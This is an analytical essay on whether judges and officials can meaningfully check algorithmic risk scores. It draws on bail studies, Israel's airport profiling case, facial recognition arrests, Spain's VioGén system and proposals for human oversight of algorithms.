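A serious objection to grading judges on their predictions is that they may have had other aims. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 40% risk of missing court because she cares for two small children, and jails a man with a 30% risk. The judge may know that she is riskier but think that jailing her would do more harm. Researchers who looked only at missed court dates would count these decisions as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

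The main studies tried to reduce this problem by choosing courts where the law restricts what judges may consider. In the city with 62 judges, they were allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges may not have followed that rule, so Angelova and colleagues also tested other aims. If the weaker judges cared mainly about preventing violence, they should have done better when the researchers counted only new violent arrests, but an estimated 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm on that measure. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, an estimated 91% did worse.

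Racial fairness did not explain the results either. After accounting for risk, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have had, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. Separate analyses by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge gave similar results. These analyses would not identify a judge who made exceptions for parents, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that their New York results still held after accounting for judges' possible concern about defendants' jobs or marriages.

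The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment, deterrence and mercy as well as risk. Researchers therefore cannot evaluate the Virginia departures in the same way.

Judges also have aims that have little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

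## What if the evidence was gathered because of the prediction?

The bail judges in these studies mostly worked from charges, criminal records and interview notes that would have existed without a risk score. In other settings, officials collect evidence about a person after an algorithm flags them, and the judge later sees the algorithm's output and the evidence in the same file.

Evidence gathered because of a prediction is not independent of it, but some of it can still be very strong. If a computer lists a passenger as a likely smuggler and police find drugs in her suitcase, the drugs are real whatever made the police look. If software suggests a suspect and a witness then picks him out of a set of photographs, the witness may be repeating the software's mistake. A judge can ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the algorithm had been wrong about this person.

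### A list of passengers that nobody could explain

Israeli police used a system of this kind at Ben Gurion Airport. In *Berger v. State of Israel* (2022), a defendant asked the Central District Court to make the police disclose why they had searched him. They had found GBL, a liquid taken as a sedative drug, in his belongings. According to *Israeli Court Criticizes Israel Police for Use of AI Tools*, an account of the case by the law firm Barnea Lande, his name came from a list compiled by a machine-learning system that predicted which incoming passengers might be involved in drug crime.

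The police could tell the court which data the system used, but not how much weight it gave each item. *Israeli Court Criticizes Predictive AI Output for Being Unexplainable and Unjustifiable* (2023), by another law firm, Gornitzky, adds that the algorithm could change those weights by itself and that some of the data had no clear connection with drugs. The system had started as a pilot that nobody declared finished, and it was unclear whether anyone had tested its accuracy. Officers also testified that nobody checked its output and that the police had no written procedure for supervising the system.

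The court concluded that it could not effectively review the system and considered its use problematic for that reason, although Israeli law did not prohibit it. A judge who doubts a PSA score can add up the points again. In *Berger*, however, not even the police could have reconstructed the listing, so even full disclosure would have given the defence little to challenge.

Barnea Lande also reports that the Israeli judge referred to an EU Court of Justice ruling that AI must not be used to identify possible drug couriers at airports. The firm does not name the ruling. The closest match is *Ligue des droits humains*, the passenger-records case, which was then three months old. But that judgment covered terrorism and serious crime in general, as Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, and the CJEU (2022) let automated screening continue under conditions. But it ruled out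 self-learning systems that can change their criteria or the weights given to them without human review. It also warned that passengers may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can explain why a program selected them. Both objections would apply to the Ben Gurion system as the officers described it.

### What a successful search proves

The GBL was good evidence that the defendant had brought drugs into the country. If the system had been wrong about him, the officers would have found nothing. But finding it could not show that they had a good reason to search him.

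The police may not have needed grounds for suspicion to make the search. CTech's *Israel Police using controversial profiling algorithm at airport in fight against drugs* reports their position that Israel's Narcotics Ordinance lets them search anyone entering the country without suspicion. Judges were uneasy about that argument. At a hearing CTech describes, about another passenger, who had no criminal record, Judge Merav Greenberg of the same court noted that the state did not claim to have listed him on the basis of concrete information. She asked whether an unexplained listing would become an "open ticket" for searches anywhere and at any time. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Anat Baron rejected the appeal but said that using a method nobody could verify raised the question of whether the search had been illegal.

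Both passengers got a hearing because the police had found something, which gives courts a misleading sample. Suppose police search 1,000 listed passengers and find drugs on 30. The list is useful if searching 1,000 passengers at random would have turned up only five with drugs, but worthless if it would also have turned up 30. In either case, a judge would see 30 defendants who had all been carrying drugs.

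The other 970 people would probably never come before a judge. In a Jerusalem Post opinion article, a fellow of the Israel Democracy Institute imagines a young woman searched on her way home from a holiday. If police find drugs and prosecutors charge her, her lawyer can ask for the investigative material. If they find nothing, the writer suggests she hire a PR consultant instead. Many people could be in her position. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports an estimate that the EU's passenger screening would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate.

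Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Israeli parliament's law committee, asked for figures showing whether the list worked, including the number of false positives and how the system compared with human analysts. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2023 that the police promised to provide data. Their legal adviser, Gilad Bahat, told the committee that officers disregarded the system more often than they followed it. If so, someone was at least filtering the list before the searches, but the drugs they found would then depend on the officers' choices as well as the algorithm's, and would be even weaker evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

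Successful searches may also have shaped the system's later predictions. According to CTech, it looked for patterns among people police had already caught at Israeli airports. Suppose 1% of passengers in each of two groups carry drugs, and police search 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second. They will catch about eight from the first and two from the second. A system that learned only from those ten would rate the first group as riskier, although both groups are equally likely to smuggle. Police would then search the first group even more, and each new arrest would seem to confirm the pattern. A developer could correct for this by counting the unsuccessful searches too, but there is no sign that anyone at Ben Gurion did.

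No court decided whether the system was legal. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) petitioned the High Court of Justice in May 2024 to stop the police from using it. According to ACRI's *Using AI in Airport Policing Decisions* (2024), the state replied that August that the police had stopped using it in April 2022 for operational reasons. The court dismissed the petition on 17 November 2024, after the state said it did not intend to use the system at the airport again. The April 2022 date is hard to reconcile with Bahat's evidence to parliament in 2023, when he spoke as though officers were still using the system.

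### What police must confirm about an anonymous tip

US courts have long dealt with anonymous callers, whom judges cannot question any more than they can question an algorithm. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, and the Supreme Court has considered several times how much of an anonymous tip they must confirm first.

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller told Montgomery police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a particular time, in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight, and drive to Dobey's Motel with cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers watched a woman leave the building, get into the car and take the most direct route towards the motel. They stopped her just before she got there and found marijuana in the attaché case. The majority thought it a close decision but upheld the stop, reasoning that a caller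 who could predict White's movements probably knew her well enough to know about the drugs.

Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed. A neighbour with a grudge might know that White drove to the motel at the same time every day, and could add a false claim about cocaine. The officers had confirmed her journey, which was itself innocent.

The Court moved closer to this view in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). A caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a Miami bus stop with a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old there in a plaid shirt, searched him and found a gun. Florida argued that the caller had described him accurately, which anyone walking past the bus stop could have done. The justices unanimously held that an accurate description was not enough to justify the search, because a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" and not only in picking out a person.

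This reasoning would leave very little corroboration for the list at Ben Gurion. Before opening the suitcase, officers could confirm that the listed passenger had landed, which is equivalent to finding the boy in the plaid shirt. The comparison doesn't extend to the outcome, because US law also permits routine border searches without suspicion.

The same distinction applies at a bail hearing. A judge who confirms that Daniel Hale is 21 and has an open shoplifting charge learns that the score describes the right man, but nothing more about whether he will be arrested again. But Hale's score has one advantage over an anonymous tip, because researchers have followed thousands of people with the same score. The caller in Miami had no record of past accuracy, and as far as the Israeli court could tell, neither did the airport system.

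In *J.L.*, the justices also refused to count the gun in the officers' favour, since the officers had to justify the search by what they knew beforehand. Judges seem able to ignore such a discovery. In a 2011 study with more than 900 US judges, Jeffrey Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich asked some to decide whether to approve a search in advance. They told others what a search had found and asked them to decide whether it had been lawful. The two groups made similar rulings.

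That result is reassuring about judges, but the hypothetical cases gave them ordinary grounds for suspicion to assess. When the only ground is a listing that nobody can explain, the drugs may be the only thing in the file that a judge can evaluate. The study also doesn't solve the problem of missing cases, because even judges unaffected by hindsight cannot learn how often a system is wrong if they see only the people it was right about.

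The Court has since become more willing to accept tips. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), an emergency caller said a pickup truck had forced her off the road. Officers found the truck and followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and found marijuana. The Court upheld the stop five to four. The majority gave weight to the caller's claim to have seen the incident herself and to the fact that emergency calls can be traced. The dissenters thought five minutes of normal driving should have counted against the tip.

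### When a witness sees the software's suspect

Facial recognition software identifies people rather than forecasting what they will do. A detective uploads an image of an unknown offender, and the software searches a database of photographs for the most similar faces. It is relevant here because many US police departments have an explicit corroboration rule, which treats a match as an investigative lead and requires officers to find other evidence before making an arrest.

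In January 2025, *The Washington Post* published an investigation into whether officers obey these rules. Its reporters examined 23 departments that had kept detailed records. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting the suspect to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", although the software only ranks faces by similarity. The reporters also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests and found that police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis.

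Since most departments keep no such records, nobody knows whether 15 out of 23 is typical. Some of the people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty. But the findings show that a written corroboration rule can fail even where it is easy to describe the evidence detectives could look for, such as fingerprints, phone records and receipts.

The Detroit police's arrest of Robert Williams shows how a case can seem to satisfy the rule. In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop. The Michigan State Police ran a blurred still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The photograph ranked ninth, but the examiner considered it the best match.

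A detective then put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She chose Williams, but she had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video. A magistrate signed a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

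The magistrate had a software match and an identification by a person, but the software, the examiner and the contractor had all compared Williams's face with the same poor picture. If he merely looked like the thief, all three were likely to make the same mistake. An alibi would not have depended on that picture. Williams had posted a video of himself in his car on the way home from work around the time of the theft, but nobody had asked him where he was.

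A witness who really saw the crime would provide better evidence, but a software search can weaken that evidence too. Suppose such a witness picks the suspect out of six photographs 60% of the time when the suspect is guilty. If police had suspected an innocent man because of where he worked, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The witness would then pick guilty suspects six times as often as innocent ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. But software that searches millions of photographs can find an innocent man who looks very like the offender, while the other five people in the line-up resemble the offender only roughly. The witness might then pick the innocent man 40% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5.

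Some newer rules take account of this. Under a 2024 Maryland law, a facial recognition match can help establish probable cause only if there is additional, *independently obtained* evidence. Detroit went further when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition result followed directly by a line-up, and they need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold the line-up.

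The Detroit rule identifies a specific kind of evidence that officers were likely to offer as support, and excludes it because of how they obtained it. Neither *Loomis* nor *Malenchik* contains a rule as precise. Courts could write a similar rule for risk scores by listing the instrument's inputs and excluding them as support. It would be harder to specify what does count, because there is no equivalent of an alibi for an offence that has not happened.

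### One interview, two documents

Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, estimates how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again, and its forecasts reach judges quickly. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire, which had 35 items in the version police used from 2019. The items cover topics such as threats, weapons, jealousy, the man's criminal record and the woman's vulnerability. A formula turned the answers into one of five risk levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what protection the police must provide and how soon they must assess her again.

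Officers may raise the risk level if they think it is too low. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, found that officers kept the computer's result in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not prove that they accepted results without thinking. But the officer who reviews the result is usually the one who has just entered the answers, so anything the officer misunderstood in the interview will affect both the level and the review.

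A woman can also ask a court for a protection order. The judge must hold a hearing within 72 hours and decide whether there are well-founded signs of an offence and an objective risk to her. The police send the court their incident report, the risk level and the main factors behind that level. The judge can question the woman and the man, and can also ask forensic specialists for a separate assessment, though there is little time for one.

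The police report and the risk level both depend heavily on the same conversation, even though they look like separate sources. Suppose a woman is too frightened to tell the police that her husband has threatened her with a knife. The report will not mention the threat, and the risk level will be lower than if she had disclosed it. A judge who compares the two will find that they agree. If she tells the judge about the knife at the hearing, that new information could show that the risk level is wrong.

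In July 2024, *The New York Times* described a case in which the hearing did not work as a check. Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old who lived near Seville, went to the police in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the VioGén result and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the Spanish state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

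The judge had given two reasons, as a corroboration rule would require. But VioGén takes the man's criminal record into account, so his lack of one had already helped to lower the risk rating. The black eye was evidence of the attack the police already knew about, and it could not show by itself whether another would follow. It was still a reason to ask more questions about a rating of negligible risk.

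Most corroboration rules would not have applied to González Escarraman. They protect the accused person from a high score, and she was in danger because of a low one. A judge who needs extra evidence to act on a high score, but not to accept a low one, will overestimate danger less often but may underestimate it more often.

One case cannot show how well VioGén predicts. *The New York Times* also reported a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Those figures can't establish VioGén's accuracy without the number of women who receive each rating. Suppose 85,000 of 100,000 women are rated negligible or low risk and 55 of them are killed, while 43 of the 15,000 with higher ratings are killed. The women with higher ratings would be more than four times as likely to be killed. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths in that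 group, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were. A judge can treat a low rating as evidence that a killing is less likely, but cannot use it to rule one out.

In January 2025, the Interior Ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 and abolished the "unappreciated" level. Every woman whose case the police assess now starts at low risk or above, so a judge can no longer cite an official finding that the police saw no appreciable risk. The change is sensible because the old label was easy to misread, but the level still depends on what a woman tells an officer in the first interview. A second interview by someone who had not seen the first result would do more to give the judge a separate source.

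### How a bail score can produce its own support

Risk scores can create evidence in US bail cases as well, because many courts use them to decide how closely to supervise people after release. Suppose Hale's score of 5 leads the judge to order weekly check-ins with a pretrial officer, while a man with a score of 2 has to check in once a month. Each man has a 5% chance of missing any given appointment. Over 12 weeks, Hale has a 46% chance of missing at least one of his 12 appointments, while the other man has a 14% chance of missing at least one of his three.

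If Hale misses one, the officer reports a violation. At the next hearing, the judge sees a high score and a violation, and may conclude that the score was right. The violation is real and new, and the PSA did not count it when it produced the 5, so it would satisfy every corroboration rule described so far. But because of his score, Hale had four times as many chances to break a condition as the other man.

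Drug tests and electronic monitoring can have the same effect, since officials find more violations among the people they watch most closely. The judge should not ignore a missed appointment, particularly if Hale has no explanation for it, but the number he kept is equally relevant. Missing one appointment out of 12 is a better record than missing one out of three, and a report that lists only violations would make the two men look the same.

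## Do warnings, timing and written reasons improve the check?

Since *Loomis*, any Wisconsin presentence report with a COMPAS score has had to carry written cautions about the tool's limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 lay people with jury experience in the United States and used fifty past cases for which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

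The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. But they did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings into plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that machine predictions have low accuracy.

Fogliato and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the scores themselves, which moved people's estimates much more than their yes-or-no answers.

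General warnings also apply equally to every score, so they don't help a judge identify which scores are wrong, even if they lead the judge to trust all of them a little less. The judge would need a warning about the particular case, such as a note that Daniel Hale was in hospital on the day he missed court.

Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's errors in a simulated medical task. Whether those errors were false positives or false negatives made no detectable difference. Perhaps warnings help more when people can see from the case itself that the AI is wrong, which is rarely possible with a forecast.

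The participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's study were not judges. Judges would see the same warnings hundreds of times, and might learn to apply them or stop reading them.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

Courts could also change the point at which the judge sees the score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this in two online experiments in which lay people judged guilt rather than predicted reoffending.

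In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements. In each case, the statements all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first. Both groups could answer "high", "medium" or "low". These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong:

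| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Answered "medium" at that step | 43% | 46% |
| Agreed with the AI at that step | 14% | 20% |

People who saw the wrong rating before judging the case themselves did much worse than people who judged first. Agudo and colleagues think the rating anchored their judgment. But the group that judged first lost most of its advantage once it saw the rating, and the remaining gap between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

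Few participants in either group accepted the wrong rating. Many chose "medium" instead, although seven witnesses had all contradicted the rating. This kind of influence would be easy to miss in court. A judge might reject a mistaken high score but still feel less sure of the defendant and add a curfew.

The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, they again did about equally badly, with only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the rating first getting all three cases right where the AI was wrong.

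Judging first may also make people less accurate when the advice is good. In the first experiment, 63% of people who saw the AI's rating first were right in both cases where it was correct, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, which was larger and used a finer scale.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on timing. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicting defendants' behaviour were most accurate when they answered before seeing the score and could then revise. But in Fogliato and colleagues' study, people who answered first gave final answers closer to the score than people who saw it from the start.

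So making the judge go first probably doesn't protect the final decision, but it does leave a record of what the judge thought without the score. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. In a bail court, this could work as follows:

1. The judge receives the charge, the criminal record and the interview notes, but no score or recommendation.
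2. The judge writes down an estimate of the risk and the facts behind it.
3. The clerk reveals the score.
4. If the judge changes the estimate, the judge records why. If the two still disagree, a second judge looks at the case.

The first step matters because the Dane County commissioner used the PSA printout partly to find pending charges, so withholding the whole printout would also withhold facts the judge needs. In the second step, the judge gives an estimate rather than a decision because the Swedish research suggests that judges who have already detained someone may then see the evidence as stronger.

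The fourth step could take a lot of judges' time. Without the printout, decisions in Dane County differed from the PSA's recommendation about 30% of the time. At that rate, a second judge would have to review six to 12 cases on an afternoon with 20 to 40 hearings. A court could refer only the largest disagreements, but the second judge would still need time to read each file.

### Looking for reasons the score is wrong

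Psychologists have a simpler technique for reducing anchoring, called considering the opposite. In an experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer had someone take a used car to car experts, suggest a high or low price, and ask what the car was worth. The suggested price influenced experts less if they also had to give arguments against it.

A judge could do the same by listing reasons why Hale's score of 5 might be too high. This would help if anchoring works by bringing supporting facts to mind, because the judge would have to consider Hale's new job as well as his missed court date. It would probably help less if the number only changes how judges use the scale.

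Barbara O'Brien found a similar benefit in 2009 with people reading a mock police file. Participants who named a suspect early tended to favour evidence against that person, but this tendency was weaker if they also had to explain why they might be wrong.

Car experts and people reading a mock file do not face a judge's workload. Neither the German sentencing experiments nor the US experiment with 340 judges tested this technique. A judge who must write one reason against the score could also meet the requirement by writing a stock reason, such as "has family nearby", in every case.

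Defence lawyers already have the job of arguing the opposite case. They would do it better if they received the score and its inputs the day before the hearing instead of minutes before it.

### Showing judges how uncertain a score is

A score of 5 is less exact than it looks, because another model that is just as accurate overall might give Hale a 3. A court could show the judge both scores, or a range.

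The university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of how much such differences matter, but it did not test this remedy, because officers saw only one score for each applicant. The two models' scores differed by about 15% of the scale on average, and the models disagreed most often in the middle of the scale, where decisions are hardest.

Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The gap could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Because there are so few places, an effect of one point would still mean about a quarter more admissions for this group.

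The result also doesn't show that the officers were checking the scores. Lee and colleagues note that the officers may have given the scores little weight, or given them substantial weight but ignored small differences. Ignoring small differences would be a sensible response to uncertainty, but the experiment can't show which the officers did.

The result applies only partly to courts. It shows that experienced professionals with a lot of other information are not always swayed by a score. But the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, without recommending a decision. A bail commissioner may have five minutes, a police statement and a printout that recommends cash bail.

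Courts could at least tell judges how often people with a given score go on to do what was predicted. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Only 18% of the people it rates as high risk reoffend, but officials do not see that figure when using it. A judge who reads "high risk" may assume the rate is closer to 80%.

That information would correct a misunderstanding, which is worthwhile even if it doesn't help the judge identify which predictions are wrong. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results are a reason not to expect much more from it.

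### Explaining overrides, or explaining everything

Many oversight rules require an explanation only from people who reject the algorithm's advice. With RisCanvi, a second person must approve any change to a rating, which makes disagreement harder. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that they defer too much, because the figure covers everyone they assess, and most of the ratings they accept may be low ratings that are correct.

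To see how this affects decisions, suppose a judge thinks that wrongly following a score is exactly as bad as wrongly rejecting it. With no paperwork, the judge should reject any score that is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that rejecting it requires a written explanation, and that the judge finds this a fifth as bad as making a wrong decision. If *p* is the probability that the score is wrong, the judge will reject it only when

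*p* > (1 − *p*) + 0.2

which means *p* must be above 60%. The judge will therefore follow scores that seem 55% likely to be wrong. A judge who also fears blame for overriding will need to be surer still.

Most judges in the large-city study did worse than the algorithm. If most overrides are mistakes, requiring judges to explain them in writing could prevent some harm. But a rule with that purpose guards against judges' mistakes, whereas a corroboration rule is meant to help judges catch the algorithm's mistakes.

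If judges had to explain every decision, the extra work would fall equally on both choices, and the threshold in the example would return to 50%. Reviewers would also have reasons for many more decisions. In Dane County, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases with a printout. A rule requiring reasons only for overrides would have left all of those decisions unexplained, including any in which the commissioner followed a bad score.

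A judge who has 30 hearings and must write reasons for each will probably start copying and pasting them. A list of past convictions is already enough to satisfy *Loomis*.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to explain a decision makes people think more carefully mainly when they know beforehand that they will have to explain it, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they decided. People who learn that they must explain a decision only after making it tend to defend it.

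A rule that requires reasons only for overrides does badly by this standard, because the judge can guess that the audience prefers agreement. A better rule would require the same short explanation whichever way the judge decides, giving one fact that the instrument did not count and the strongest fact against the decision. A court could save time by having another judge review a random sample in detail, as long as the sample included decisions that followed the score. This proposal needs testing on judges before anyone assumes that it works.

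### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

These remedies all assume that a person can supervise an algorithm under the right conditions. Ben Green, who ran several of the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and concluded that they have two serious flaws.

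The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Agudo and colleagues cite Green's point that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate is harder than making a prediction oneself. To check Hale's score, a judge has to estimate his risk and also work out whether the instrument's estimate or the judge's own is more likely to be wrong.

An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) supports this part of the argument. Participants saw an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance and could adjust them. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. People can easily recognize a large error only if they already know roughly what the right answer is.

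Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty tools seem acceptable. A legislature that doubts an instrument can allow it anyway because a judge will make the final decision. If the instrument then does harm, the judge takes the blame, while the officials who chose it and the company that sold it can cite the rule in their defense. On this view, a corroboration rule that doesn't work is worse than no rule, because without the rule the legislature might have rejected the instrument.

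Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Some people in some jobs can supervise algorithms. In the study of hotline screening, child welfare workers were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. Lee and colleagues describe another study of child welfare screening, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Those workers had callers' accounts and other information that the algorithm lacked, which suggests that supervision depends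 heavily on what the supervisor knows.

In 2023, Johann Laux proposed improving human oversight rather than relying on it less. He would build distrust of the overseers into the system through measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and review by others. These measures avoid depending on one alert person, but a bail court would struggle to pay for them.

Judges, and not only algorithms, should arguably have to prove themselves too. Judges who decide without scores have never had to show that they predict well, and the New York and large-city studies suggest that many do not. If a court rejects an instrument because nobody has proved that judges can supervise it, the same judges will still decide defendants' cases without it. Green's proposal is most convincing when the agency compares judges using the instrument with judges deciding alone, and with cheaper changes such as text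 reminders.

Lee and colleagues side with Green on one important point. They warn against reading their own result as an endorsement of human oversight.

### Proof before adoption in practice

In March 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a framework that partly matches Green's proposal. A task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, wrote it for agencies deciding whether to buy or keep an AI system.

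The framework classifies any system that influences bail, sentencing or parole as "substantial risk". It recommends at least six months of pilot testing against current practice, validation by experts independent of both the vendor and the agency, and a full reassessment every year. People must be able to challenge decisions that the system influenced. Staff must also be trained about automation bias, which article 14 of the EU AI Act also addresses.

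The Council on Criminal Justice defines meaningful human oversight more concretely than the court rulings do. The reviewer needs access to information, enough time, training, the authority to override, documentation and accountability. A judge who decides from a printout in three minutes probably does not meet this standard.

As written, the framework also says that an agency should generally avoid a system that poses substantial risk and brings "minimal, uncertain, or no improvement". A court that applied this test to the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in outcomes, would have trouble justifying the PSA. It could still argue that the scores made decisions more consistent, but it would have to show that the consistency was worth the risk.

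In other respects, the framework falls short of what Green wants. It is voluntary, and agencies may adapt it. The head of the agency approves a high-risk system, and community representatives only advise. The framework has agencies record a reason whenever staff override the system, but not when they agree with it. It does call for detailed decision logs and public reports on how often staff override the system and why, but an override rate cannot show whether staff caught the system's errors.

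A six-month pilot may also be too short to detect changes in defendants' behaviour. The Dane County trial covered roughly 4,700 cases in 30 months, so six months there would give about 950. A court would need about 12,000 cases to reliably detect a fall in missed court dates from 20% to 18%.

Testing the check itself would be much easier. A court could give judges 40 old files, ten of them containing an error planted by researchers, such as someone else's conviction, and count how many errors the judges found. It could repeat the exercise with the score hidden at first, or with a different form for written reasons. This would show whether judges notice when a score is wrong, without putting any defendant at risk. It would not show whether they can do the harder part of the job, which is recognising when a correctly calculated score fits a defendant badly.

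The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) applies the framework to three hypothetical uses, none of which involves a judge reading a risk score: AI that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI tools for public defenders, and systems that classify state prisoners.

Michigan now has a real example of the third. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state's corrections department planned to start testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move around and which courses he can take. The department expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated that figure. It could mean, for example, that wrong predictions would fall from 20 in 100 to 14, or that correct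 ones would rise from 60 in 100 to 78.

The department chose to run a pilot before deciding on wider use, as the framework recommends. If the pilot measures only how well the system predicts violence, the department will not find out whether staff can recognise when the system has put a prisoner at the wrong level.
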